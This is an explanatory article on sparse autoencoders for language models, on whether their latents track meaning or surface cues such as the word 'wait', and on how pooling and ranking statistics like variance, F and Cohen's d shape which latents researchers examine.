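# How to judge whether a sparse autoencoder latent carries meaning or only separates texts statistically

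## What a latent is and what it means to call one semantic

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents that activity using a few active units out of many thousands. Each unit is called a latent, and the number it outputs on a given piece of text is its activation, which is zero on most text. To find out what a latent stands for, researchers collect the passages on which its activation is highest, look for what the passages have in common, and write a short label such as "Arabic script" or "Golden Gate Bridge".

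Such a label can be wrong even if nobody has made an obvious mistake. Suppose a researcher compares worked solutions to hard problems with ordinary web pages, finds a latent that is active throughout the solutions and almost inactive on the web pages, and labels it "reasoning". Written-out reasoning often contains the word "wait", where the text stops to check something, so a latent that detects only that word would give the same result. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* to show that the contrast between the two sets of texts is weak evidence for the label. They add that the obvious follow-up, artificially increasing the latent's activation, does not help much. The model writes "wait" more often and may well then reconsider its answer because of habits it already had, so a latent that only detects a word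 can appear to control reasoning.

Here the word "wait" is a surface cue, a property of a text's form that can trigger a latent whatever the text means. Punctuation, layout, length and stock phrases can also be surface cues.

### Tokens, activation vectors and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token internally as an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer updates this vector, mixing in information from earlier tokens, and the end of the network turns the result into a score for every token that could come next. An SAE takes its vectors from one place in the model, so each of its latents belongs to that place and that model. The place may be the residual stream, which is the running total to which every layer adds, or the output of a single component. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues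 (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that the choice of place determines what the SAE can find.

In some components each number is the output of one neuron. Researchers gave up on studying neurons individually because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more independent properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, meaning its own weighted combination of neurons. A space of 512 numbers has room for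 only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so a larger set of directions must overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few properties are present at once, which is usually true of text because a sentence touches only a handful of thousands of possible topics.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways they can arise. In the simplest, properties lie along directions that are at right angles to each other but not aligned with any single neuron. Bricken and colleagues found a further cause. Take one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or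 about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even without superposition.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence for superposition. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's estimate from a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and the negative side of a neuron, taken separately) have one main job. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. If Cammarata is right, one reason for building SAEs becomes weaker, but the problem with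 labels remains. His best-known example is an image-model neuron that people had described as responding to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which he now attributes to a V-shaped contour common to both.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces its latents

Write x for the activation vector of one token. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in x for every latent, adds a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative:

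f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Here f is the list of all the activations, W holds one row of weights per latent, b and c are constants that training adjusts, and ReLU is the operation that turns negative numbers into zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector. Each latent has a decoder direction d, a vector of length 1 that the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. With m latents the reconstruction is

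x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

and training adjusts all the weights, constants and directions to make this quantity small, on average, over a very large number of tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes latent activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without this penalty, the network could reconstruct its input perfectly well without untangling it. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors of 512 numbers each, and did most of their analysis on a set of 4,096 latents.

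A made-up example with three neurons and four latents shows the steps. Let x = (3.4, 1.2, 0). For simplicity, let the encoder weights equal the decoder directions, b be zero, and every constant in c be −0.1.

| Latent | Decoder direction | Weighted sum of x | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| B | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.72 | 0 |

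Two latents are active. The decoder adds 2.9 times A's direction to 1.9 times B's and gets (3.26, 1.18, 0), which is close to x, with a squared error of 0.02. At λ = 0.2 the sparsity penalty is 0.2 × 4.8 = 0.96, so the loss is 0.98. Activations of exactly 3 and 2 would reconstruct x perfectly but give a loss of 1.00, so training leads to the slightly inaccurate reconstruction. The first neuron's activation is 3.4, of which 1.8 comes from A and 1.6 from B, but that value alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

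Other SAE designs limit activity differently. A TopK SAE drops the activity penalty and keeps only the K largest activations for each token, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent. These choices affect which latents the SAE learns. In a synthetic experiment with 128 known features, Lamsiyah and colleagues report that a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them at K = 20 but only 23.4% at K = 50. Recovery can't be measured this way in a language model because its true features aren't known.

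The SAE's training loss favors directions that reconstruct activation vectors with little latent activity, and it has no term for meaning. Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect surface cues among these directions. They model the activation vector on reasoning text as a·v + b·g. The vector v is a fixed direction shared by all the reasoning texts and represents a recurring cue such as "wait". The vector g is random, spreads evenly over many other directions, and represents everything that varies when the same reasoning is reworded or reordered. They then assume the SAE has a perfect set of directions, so any loss of information must come from the penalty on activity.

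That penalty shrinks the magnitude of every coordinate by λ/2 and sets any coordinate smaller than λ/2 to zero. With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the cue's coordinate drops from 1 to 0.9. If g spreads over 900 directions, each of its coordinates has a typical size of 1/30, so the threshold of 0.1 is three standard deviations from zero. By their theorem, less than 0.3% of g's energy (the sum of its squared coordinates) then remains on average. The remaining share shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows, and a comparable bound holds for TopK.

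The theorem depends heavily on how Ma and colleagues set the problem up. In their setup, the cue is the only thing that all reasoning texts have in common. If a language model did keep one stable direction for reasoning, the same algebra would preserve it as easily as it preserves "wait". So the theorem shows why this kind of training is likely to produce a cue detector, but it leaves open whether a reasoning latent also exists. Ma and colleagues use it to motivate their experiments, in which they insert cue words into unrelated text and paraphrase real reasoning.

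### Five claims behind one label

Someone who calls a unit "the reasoning latent" may be claiming any of the following:

1. The latent separates two groups of text.
2. One describable rule covers its activations.
3. The rule concerns meaning and not form.
4. The pattern comes from what the model learned.
5. The model uses the latent in producing its output.

Researchers often confuse these claims. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly distinguish, across the literature, between recovering a known structure, describing a latent correctly, identifying the model's own computation, and doing well on a practical task. They stress that success at one does not imply success at another, so each claim needs its own evidence.

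Separation is the easiest to show. It requires two groups of labelled passages, the latent's activations on both, and a measure of how much the activations differ between the groups, preferably on passages not used to pick the latent. The "wait" detector passes this test easily.

To show that one rule covers a latent's activations, a researcher has to check both whether the rule holds when the latent is active and whether the latent is active when the rule holds. Bricken and colleagues did this for a latent they labelled "Arabic script". They scored every token by how much more likely it is in Arabic script than in the data at large. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5, so the label fits strong activations much better than weak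 ones. The latent also missed some Arabic text, including the prefix "al-" ("the"), and a different Arabic-script latent fired there. Over 40 million tokens, the latent's activations had a correlation of 0.74 with the score.

Gaps like the one at "al-" are common. Researchers call it splitting when several latents divide one concept among them, and absorption when a specialised latent activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. In either case, an inactive latent does not show that the model lacks the information. Lamsiyah and colleagues also grade the evidence for a label. They count it as weak if the label rests only on selected activating passages, and as moderate if the label predicts activations on unseen positive and negative examples. For anything stronger, they want hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the positives but lack the property, and a check that the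 label does not fit neighbouring latents equally well.

Even a perfect record on the last two claims doesn't show whether the rule concerns meaning. The evidence has to come from texts that express the same content in different words and texts that use the same words without that content. The Arabic-script latent activates on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which share a script, so it follows the writing system, as its label indicates. What counts as evidence against a label depends on what the label describes. If a latent doesn't activate on "hold on, let me check that again", that counts against the label "reconsidering an earlier step" but not against the label "the word *wait*".

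Detectors of form can be real and useful. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of language identity. One group of researchers removes it from text representations so that a search engine matches documents by content across languages. Another strengthens it to make a model answer in a chosen language. Neither use requires the underlying units to carry meaning. The line between form and meaning is also blurry in places. IBTimes UK describes one of Cammarata's language neurons, which responds to the letters "iy", then to "diy", then to "do it yourself", a progression from a spelling to an idea.

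Calling a latent semantic implies that its pattern comes from what the model learned. But an SAE is trained on activations, which depend on text, and text has regularities of its own. Bricken and colleagues warn that an SAE's latents could in principle reflect only structure in the data, not how the network works. One check is to look for the same latent in a second model. They found a close match to their Arabic-script latent, with a correlation of 0.91, in a model that differed only in its random starting point, and they take such matches as a sign that these units exist beyond a single model. However, both models were trained on the same data, so the match cannot by itself distinguish a learned feature from a regularity of the text. A more direct check is to repeat the analysis on a model with random weights, which has learned nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, in several settings,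 overall interpretability scores were similar for trained and random models. An apparent meaning that persists without any learning is a statistical artefact, as is one that arises by chance or from a confound in the texts.

Only an intervention can show whether the model uses a latent. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic-script latent to zero over a passage and ran the rest of the model, its predictions for the Arabic-script tokens got worse. This is good evidence because the SAE's training never took the model's output into account, so the effect could not have been built in. But interventions can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case, from work by Makelov and co-authors, in which an edit changed a model's answer through a pathway the model does not use when left alone. Conversely, removing a latent that the model does use may change nothing if a second pathway carries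 the same information. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that a latent can have a clear description and a causal effect but still give no stable direction for steering (pushing the output one way by adding a multiple of the decoder direction).

The "wait" detector could satisfy four of the five claims. It separates the piles of text, one rule describes it, the model may well have learned to treat the word specially, and turning the latent up changes the output. It fails only the claim about meaning, which is the claim we make when we label it "reasoning".

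### Definitions that researchers use

The literature usually calls a latent a "feature", but that word has several uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an element of an SAE's dictionary, and a node in a circuit (a part of the network that produces a particular behaviour). Another survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), uses the word for manipulable internal objects associated with concepts of interest. Calling a latent a feature in this sense assumes that it is linked to a concept, which is what needs to be tested.

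Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) distinguish features from concepts in *Position*, a paper that defends SAEs as tools for discovering unknown concepts. They define a feature as one of the numerical values that represent an input, and a concept as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have and that someone can state in ordinary language. They call a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

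This definition requires only that a latent follow one describable rule, which can concern either form or meaning. "Contains the word *wait*" is a concept under it, so the word detector counts as interpretable. The paper's own examples are mixed. One latent is labeled "Something that ends in 'it'", which is about spelling. Another is labeled "Byzantine Empire", and its example passages include French and Spanish sentences about the eastern Roman empire, which suggests it may follow the subject across different wordings. Including rules about form is not a problem for Peng and colleagues' purpose, because someone who wants to know which properties of a headline attract readers may be glad to learn that "how to" phrasing does.

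Ma and colleagues define something much narrower, a "genuine reasoning feature", which has to meet three criteria at once:

- *Specificity.* The latent activates reliably on text that involves reasoning, and substantially less on text that does not.
- *No response to mere cue words.* It stays inactive on non-reasoning text that happens to contain phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
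- *Stability under paraphrase.* Changing the tone, vocabulary or presentation, while keeping the logical content, does not substantially change its activation.

The "wait" detector meets the specificity criterion but fails the other two. The same criteria apply to subjects other than reasoning. In general, a semantic latent activates on a meaning across different wordings, but not when only the wording is present.

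Ma and colleagues call their definition intentionally strict and acknowledge its drawbacks. A latent that responds partly to a cue and partly to the reasoning itself fails, although it carries some information about reasoning. If the model spreads reasoning over many latents, each of them fails too. The criteria are also meant to identify the model's reasoning processes, but all three concern only which texts activate a latent. Because they test for meaning and not for use, a latent that recognises reasoning in text, however it is worded, would pass even if the model did not use that latent when working through a problem.

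Another approach defines a latent by its effect on what the model writes. Shu and colleagues divide the methods for explaining latents into input-based and output-based ones. The simplest output-based method multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to score the next token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the latent promotes, and they serve as its description. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) argue that inputs alone cannot settle what concept a latent represents, because its role in the model includes its effects. They acknowledge that descriptions built from tokens work poorly for anything that single words do not express well, such as position in a text.

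The definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same latent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe one that activates mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business but promotes tokens about war. They conclude that it promotes the idea of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Under the definition of Peng and colleagues, the latent is interpretable if its values track business competition. A researcher who looks only at activating passages will give it that label, while one who looks only at promoted tokens will call it a "war" latent. The label "war" fails the specificity criterion of Ma and colleagues because the latent is active on business text that describes no fighting. The label "business competition" might meet their criteria, but testing it would require rewriting some of the sentences.

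*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each latent two scores. The input score measures how closely the tokens that activate the latent match the tokens it promotes, and the output score measures how strongly it pushes the model towards those tokens. One latent activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near 0. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent promotes "hair" and has an output score of 0.81 but an input score of 0, so the word "hair" does not activate it. Moderate steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. A researcher would label this latent "hair" from its outputs but not from the passages that activate it.

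Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output descriptions of 100 latents of the model Gemma 2 by hand. The two were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23%, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, such as business and war, and for another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input one. The researchers found no clear relation for the remaining 13%. They included only latents whose descriptions had already passed both an input test and an output test, so the descriptions probably disagree more often among latents in general.

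## Choosing which latents to examine by variance or group difference

An SAE has too many latents to test every label properly. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses an SAE with 65,536 latents. At five minutes each, a person would need about 5,500 hours just to look at them all. So researchers rank the latents by a statistic that is quick to compute and examine those at the top. The choice of statistic is important because latents below the cutoff are never tested.

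The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Run each passage through the model and encode every token with the SAE.
2. Combine each latent's activations over the passage into one number, which researchers call pooling.
3. Score each latent from these numbers across all the passages, and rank.

### Pooling a latent's activations over a passage

Max pooling keeps the highest activation in the passage, mean pooling takes the average over all tokens, and sum pooling adds the activations up. They can disagree sharply. Here are three invented latents on a passage of 200 tokens:

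| Latent | Activation | Maximum | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.5 on every token | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Ten spikes | 10 on ten tokens, otherwise 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 100 |
| One spike | 10 on one token, otherwise 0 | 10 | 0.05 | 10 |

Mean pooling gives higher scores to latents that are active over much of the passage and nearly erases the single spike. It also gives the steady latent and the ten-spike latent the same score, an ambiguity that *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) describes for sentence vectors in general. Max pooling separates those two latents but doesn't distinguish one spike from ten.

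Ma and colleagues chose max pooling for their reasoning study because it keeps the most salient activation and depends less on a passage's length or on repetitions of the same cue. The maximum still depends somewhat on length. If a latent is active on one token in a thousand, at random, a 100-token passage has about a 10% chance of containing an active token, and a 1,000-token passage has a 63% chance. If one group's passages are much longer than the other's, as worked solutions usually are compared with direct answers, the latent will separate the groups by length alone. Cutting every passage to the same number of tokens removes this effect.

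Sum pooling depends most directly on length, since doubling a passage roughly doubles the sum, but it also counts repeated weak activations. In a document-search experiment, *Latent Terms* (2026) found that sum pooling consistently did a little better than max pooling and attributed the gap to this accumulated evidence. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) summed activations over each text, then set each sum to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise. Classifiers trained on these binary values outperformed those trained on word counts or the model's raw activations at tasks such as detecting toxic text. So for some purposes it is enough to know whether a latent was active.

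No pooling method is best for every task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared ways of pooling a model's activations for texts about environmental, social and governance matters. Max pooling did best on the social and governance tasks, while using only the last token's activation did best on the environmental task. According to the paper, max pooling is also more sensitive to outliers than mean pooling, because one odd token can set the score for a whole passage.

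*SLAM* (Harel-Canada and Sahai, 2026), a study that looks for latents tied to grammatical constructions, runs the SAE on each token's activation vector instead of averaging the vectors first and running it once per passage. An SAE is trained on the vectors of individual tokens, so an average is unlike its training inputs. Averaging also discards information about position that distinguishes constructions.

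For example, a latent might have a weighted sum, including its constant, of 9 on one token and −1 on each of 99 others. Encoding token by token gives an activation of 9 on the one token and 0 elsewhere, so the maximum is 9 and the mean is 0.09. If we average the token vectors first, the weighted sum is the average of the individual sums, (9 − 99)/100 = −0.9. ReLU turns that into zero, so the latent appears inactive on the passage.

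With a TopK SAE, the shortcut of encoding the average vector can also activate a latent that is inactive on every token. Suppose K is 1 and latents A, B and C have weighted sums of 5, 3 and 0 on one token and 0, 3 and 5 on another. Only A is active on the first token and only C on the second. On the average vector the sums are 2.5, 3 and 2.5, so only B is active.

Averaging first is sound if the SAE was trained on averages. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained such SAEs on chunks of 32 to 512 tokens from the model Qwen3.5-9B. They then drew 1,000 latents at random from each SAE and tested them blind. A latent passed if at least six of its ten strong contexts shared a stable concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. Of the latents trained to rebuild a chunk's average, 34.8% passed, compared with 17.2% for a standard token-level SAE.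 Pooling over longer spans seems to produce more latents about content, though about two thirds of the chunk-level latents still failed.

### The variance of a latent

Once each latent has one number per passage, the simplest way to rank latents is by how much that number varies. Suppose a latent is active on a fraction p of the passages. Where it is active, its pooled value has mean m and standard deviation s, and elsewhere it is zero. Its average over all passages is pm. The average of its square is p(s² + m²), because the mean square of any quantity equals its variance plus its squared mean. Subtracting the squared average gives the variance:

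variance = p(s² + m²) − p²m² = p·s² + p(1 − p)·m²

The first term comes from differences among the passages where the latent is active. The second comes from the contrast between active and inactive passages and is usually larger. The factor p(1 − p) is highest when the latent is active on half the passages and shrinks towards zero as the latent becomes rare.

Ranking by variance can put a latent that responds to formatting, such as bulleted lists, above one that responds to a rare concept. If the formatting latent is active on half the passages (p = 0.5), with mean m = 2 and standard deviation s = 0.5 when active, its variance is 0.125 + 1 = 1.125. If the concept latent is active on one passage in fifty but much more strongly (p = 0.02, m = 5, s = 1), its variance is 0.02 + 0.49 = 0.51. At that frequency, the concept latent would need a mean activation of about 7.5 to match the formatting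 latent's variance.

Filtering by average activation, which is also common, disadvantages rare latents even more. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) keeps the latents with the highest mean absolute activation, which it calls their energy, because its statistical method cannot handle tens of thousands of latents when there are fewer passages than latents. For the two latents above, the mean is pm, which is 1.0 for the formatting latent and 0.1 for the other, a ratio of ten to one instead of about two to one. One reason the paper gives for the filter is that high-energy latents are more likely to encode meaningful patterns, which the example makes doubtful. Its other reason, that these latents leave enough signal to analyse, is sounder.

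### Splitting variance between and within groups

If the passages carry labels, a researcher can ask how much of a latent's variance the labels account for. Total variance splits exactly into a between-group part, which comes from the difference between the group averages, and a within-group part, which comes from differences among passages with the same label. With two groups of equal size, the between-group part is the square of half the difference between the two averages. The F-statistic compares the two parts. For two groups and N passages in total,

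F = (N − 2) × between-group variance ÷ within-group variance

Suppose the concept latent is active on 4% of the passages in group one and none in group two, which gives the same 2% overall. The group averages are 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 and 0, so the between-group variance is 0.1² = 0.01, or about 2% of the total variance of 0.51. Suppose the formatting latent is active on 60% of group one and 40% of group two, perhaps because the texts came from different websites. Its group averages are 1.2 and 0.8, so its between-group variance is 0.2² = 0.04, or about 3.6% of the total variance of 1.125. With 1,000 passages, F is about 20 for the concept latent and 37 for the formatting latent.

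So the formatting latent ranks first again, even though we have now used the labels. Yet every passage that activates the concept latent belongs to group one, while four in ten of those that activate the formatting latent belong to group two. The concept latent scores low because it is inactive on 96% of group one, and the difference between those passages and the other 4% counts as within-group variance. Any latent that responds to one part of a broad category will score low for the same reason, such as a latent for proof by contradiction, which would be inactive on most reasoning texts.

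The low rank depends on the passages as much as on the latent. If the researcher rebuilds group one so that 80% of its passages contain the concept, the same latent has a variance of 6.4, of which 4 (62.5%) lies between the groups, and it easily exceeds the formatting latent on both measures. A researcher looking for a particular concept should therefore collect passages that nearly all contain it, rather than passages from a broad category where it only sometimes appears.

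### Mean difference, Cohen's d and other group scores

The most direct group score is the mean difference, which is the latent's average pooled value in one group minus its average in the other. It favours latents with large activations, even unreliable ones. In a group of 500 passages, a single activation of 100 gives the same average (0.2) as twenty activations of 5, if all the others are zero.

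Cohen's d corrects for this by dividing the mean difference by the pooled standard deviation, which is the typical spread within the groups:

d = (mean of group one − mean of group two) ÷ pooled standard deviation

Cohen's d is large when the difference between groups is large compared with the ordinary variation inside each group. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The single passage at 100 gives a d of about 0.06, and the twenty passages at 5 give 0.29. Ma and colleagues ranked all latents by d and took the top 100 as their candidates for reasoning latents. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) uses a similar measure. It converts each latent's activations to z-scores (distances from the latent's own mean, in standard deviations) and then takes the absolute mean difference.

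For fixed group sizes, F is d² multiplied by a constant, so F and the absolute value of d rank latents in the same order. Doing well on both is therefore only one piece of evidence. The sign of d also shows which group has the higher average. The next table gives the scores for the two example latents, along with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen passage from group one scores higher than a randomly chosen passage from group two, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

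| Score | Concept latent | Formatting latent |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.51 | 1.125 |
| Between-group share of variance | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Mean difference | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Cohen's d | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| AUROC | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Difference in how often it is active | 4 points | 20 points |
| Ratio of how often it is active | infinite | 1.5 |
| Share of its active passages in group one | 100% | 60% |

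Only the ratio and the share of active passages rank the concept latent first. But these two measures can overrate rare latents, because a latent that is active on a single passage also gets an infinite ratio and a share of 100%. They therefore need a minimum number of active passages. Ma and colleagues checked their ranking by d against AUROC and a frequency ratio and found consistent results, which suggests that their top candidates were not rare latents.

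Jiang and colleagues max-pool each document, reduce each latent to present or absent, and rank latents by the difference in their frequency between two datasets. They tested this on film descriptions sorted by genre and on answers that one model had written in different tones. A language model scored how closely the top five latents matched the known difference, with 1 for the same, 0.5 for related and 0 for unrelated. The averages were 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. Some of the matches were indirect. For answers written in an "organized" tone, one top latent was labeled "Q/A transition points in educational content". That latent separates the two sets of answers, but its label describes a feature of layout or genre that tends to go with being organized.

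Harel-Canada and Sahai collected 46,579 pairs of sentences covering 104 grammatical and discourse phenomena, such as the passive voice. The two sentences in a pair have the same content and differ only in the construction. For each latent, they multiply the size of the mean difference by its purity, which is the fraction of pairs where the latent is more active on the sentence with the construction, and by its consistency across five subject areas, such as finance and sports. Only about 2–4% of the raw candidates pass. The consistency term is useful for other purposes too, since it removes latents that differ between the groups only because of one subject area. Purity works well here because every sentence on one side of a pair contains the construction, so a good detector should activate on all of them.

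These scores all consider one latent at a time. Another approach trains a classifier on many latents together and ranks them by how much the classifier relies on each. Zhang, Liu and Du (2025), in *SAE-FiRE*, compared the two approaches on transcripts of company earnings calls, predicting whether the next reported earnings would beat forecasts. Ranking by F gave an AUROC of 0.664 with the larger of two models and 0.646 with the smaller, while ranking with an ensemble of decision trees gave 0.668 and 0.657. The gain is small, and joint rankings have a drawback for interpretation, since the classifier may rely on only one of several latents that carry the same information. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* ranks each latent by its median position over many fits, because the coefficients of its sparse classifier are biased and depend on how many latents are included.

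### What reaches the top of an activity ranking

The formatting latent was an invented example. In real models, two other kinds of latent take up many of the top places in rankings by overall activity or importance.

One kind comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the activation vector, often on particular tokens such as the first. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten language models, 70–99.9% of the variance in activation vectors lies along a single direction, the first principal component. A TopK SAE can reconstruct this direction equally well in many ways, using either one latent that points along it or several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. Each training run ends up with a different set of latents for this direction.

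Delisle and Tan ranked latents by importance, measured as the rise in the model's prediction error when they set the latent to zero. They then checked whether each latent had a counterpart with a similar decoder direction in an SAE trained from a different random start. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents picked at random. The most important latents were also hard to describe. For Pythia-1.4B, one language model wrote descriptions of the top 100, and another used the descriptions to predict activations on new text, with an AUROC of 0.551, barely above chance. When Delisle and Tan trained the SAE with the dominant direction removed, the AUROC was 0.732. Scores also rose for most other affected models but fell for Llama-3.1-8B.

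Their ranking used importance rather than the variance of each latent's activations, but the same latents probably also rank high on variance, because reconstructing the direction that varies most takes large and variable activations. The problem can be reduced by leaving out latents whose decoder directions are aligned with the first principal component (a squared cosine of 0.01 or more), which removed only 0.7–3.9% of the latents in use. The 50 most important remaining latents had counterparts in other runs 77.5–96% of the time. Dropping the first token can also help, depending on the model. It cut the dominant direction's share of variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The two Gemma 2 models did not have the problem.

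Rankings that use labels seem much less affected by the dominant direction. For each of four text-classification tasks, Delisle and Tan also picked the 20 latents that carried the most information about the labels, once from ordinary SAEs and once from SAEs trained without the dominant direction. Average accuracy with the two sets of latents differed by less than one percentage point for every model.

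Dense latents are active on a large share of tokens, often more than 10%. Many researchers have regarded them as a flaw in training, and some have added penalties to the training loss to remove them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether training causes dense latents. They took an SAE for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, found the directions that its dense latents covered, removed those directions from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents came back. So dense latents reflect something in the model's activations, and deleting them as noise discards information.

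But that doesn't make them semantic. Sun and colleagues sorted the ones they could explain into types, most of which concern form or the mechanics of prediction. Some latents track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Some raise or lower the chance of every next token that begins with a certain letter, and others adjust how confident the model's prediction is. A researcher looking for concepts can set these aside with little loss.

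Some dense latents in the middle layers are harder to classify. They are active over long stretches of text and appear to follow the current topic. One pair tracked facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare and a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues steered with such pairs, a language-model judge could usually match the result to one of the two latents by comparing it with activating text from the same passage, and found only 2–5% of cases unclear. With activating text from other passages, it found 53–80% unclear. These latents may well carry information about content, but no fixed label would describe them. The researchers explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

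### How much the choice of ranking changes the result

Ranking by activity and ranking by group difference can select almost entirely different latents. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) prompted GPT-2 small with sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object, leaving the model to fill in the recipient's name. He trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the model's activations at the last token and looked for latents that were active when a particular name was the recipient but not when the same name was the giver. Their mean activations were 30 to 52 in one role and 0 to 7 in the other.

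He then rebuilt the activation vectors from subsets of latents. The ten most active latents on each sentence accounted for 84% of the variance in the vectors. The ten most name-selective latents accounted for 21%, all fifteen that he studied for 30.7%, and the full SAE for 99.7%. Ranking latents by their contribution to variance would mostly have picked out others, perhaps ones about the place, the object or the sentence structure. These figures only show how much of the vector a label such as "the recipient is Mary" leaves undescribed. They don't show that the name latents are unimportant, or that the remaining 69% has nothing to do with names.

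Among the ten most selective latents, Munigety also found that removing a latent tended to hurt the model's prediction less when the ratio between its activations in the two roles was more extreme (a correlation of −0.56). With only ten latents, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. Extreme ratios are still suspect, though, because they can come from a denominator near zero. The highest ratio, 321 to 1, does, so a small change in its denominator would change it enormously.

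In a larger comparison, *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) trained small networks to identify the topic of each token in a conversation, from seven business topics such as legal, financial and healthcare. They used 10,000 synthetic conversations and activations from ten layers of Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. At each layer they kept 150 of 16,384 latents and varied the rule for choosing them. One rule kept the latents with the largest summed activation and ignored the topic labels. Another used the F-statistic. A third, the group lasso, fitted a single classifier to all the latents, with a penalty that removes most of them.

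Each network's score is its macro-F1, which balances missed tokens against false alarms and averages over the topics. For the smaller model, the unlabelled rule did nearly as well as the others, scoring 94.3 to 96.2 against 95.7 to 96.4 for the F-statistic. For the larger model it fell behind with all three types of network, and in the worst case it scored 87.4 against 96.4. The gap was wider on text that the model wrote itself. On this text, the same network assigned 69% of tokens to a topic the user had asked about when it used the most active latents, and 95% with the latents that had the highest F. The F-statistic and the group lasso stayed within half a point of each other in macro-F1, and the F-statistic needs only one pass through the data.

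This is good evidence that label-based ranking finds more useful latents at the same budget. It is weaker evidence that these latents carry meaning, because a classifier would identify billing text better with either a detector for the word "invoice" or a detector for the idea of payment.

### When variance is a reasonable first filter

A researcher who has labelled passages and knows which contrast matters has little reason to start from variance. Variance is more useful when there are no labels, or when the aim is to see what a collection of texts contains. Unlike a group score, variance doesn't depend on the labels, so ranking by it can't favour latents that match them by chance in this sample. The top hundred of 65,536 latents ranked by d may include some of these. Variance is therefore a fair way to shorten the list before a group comparison on the same passages, as long as the researcher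 keeps many latents.

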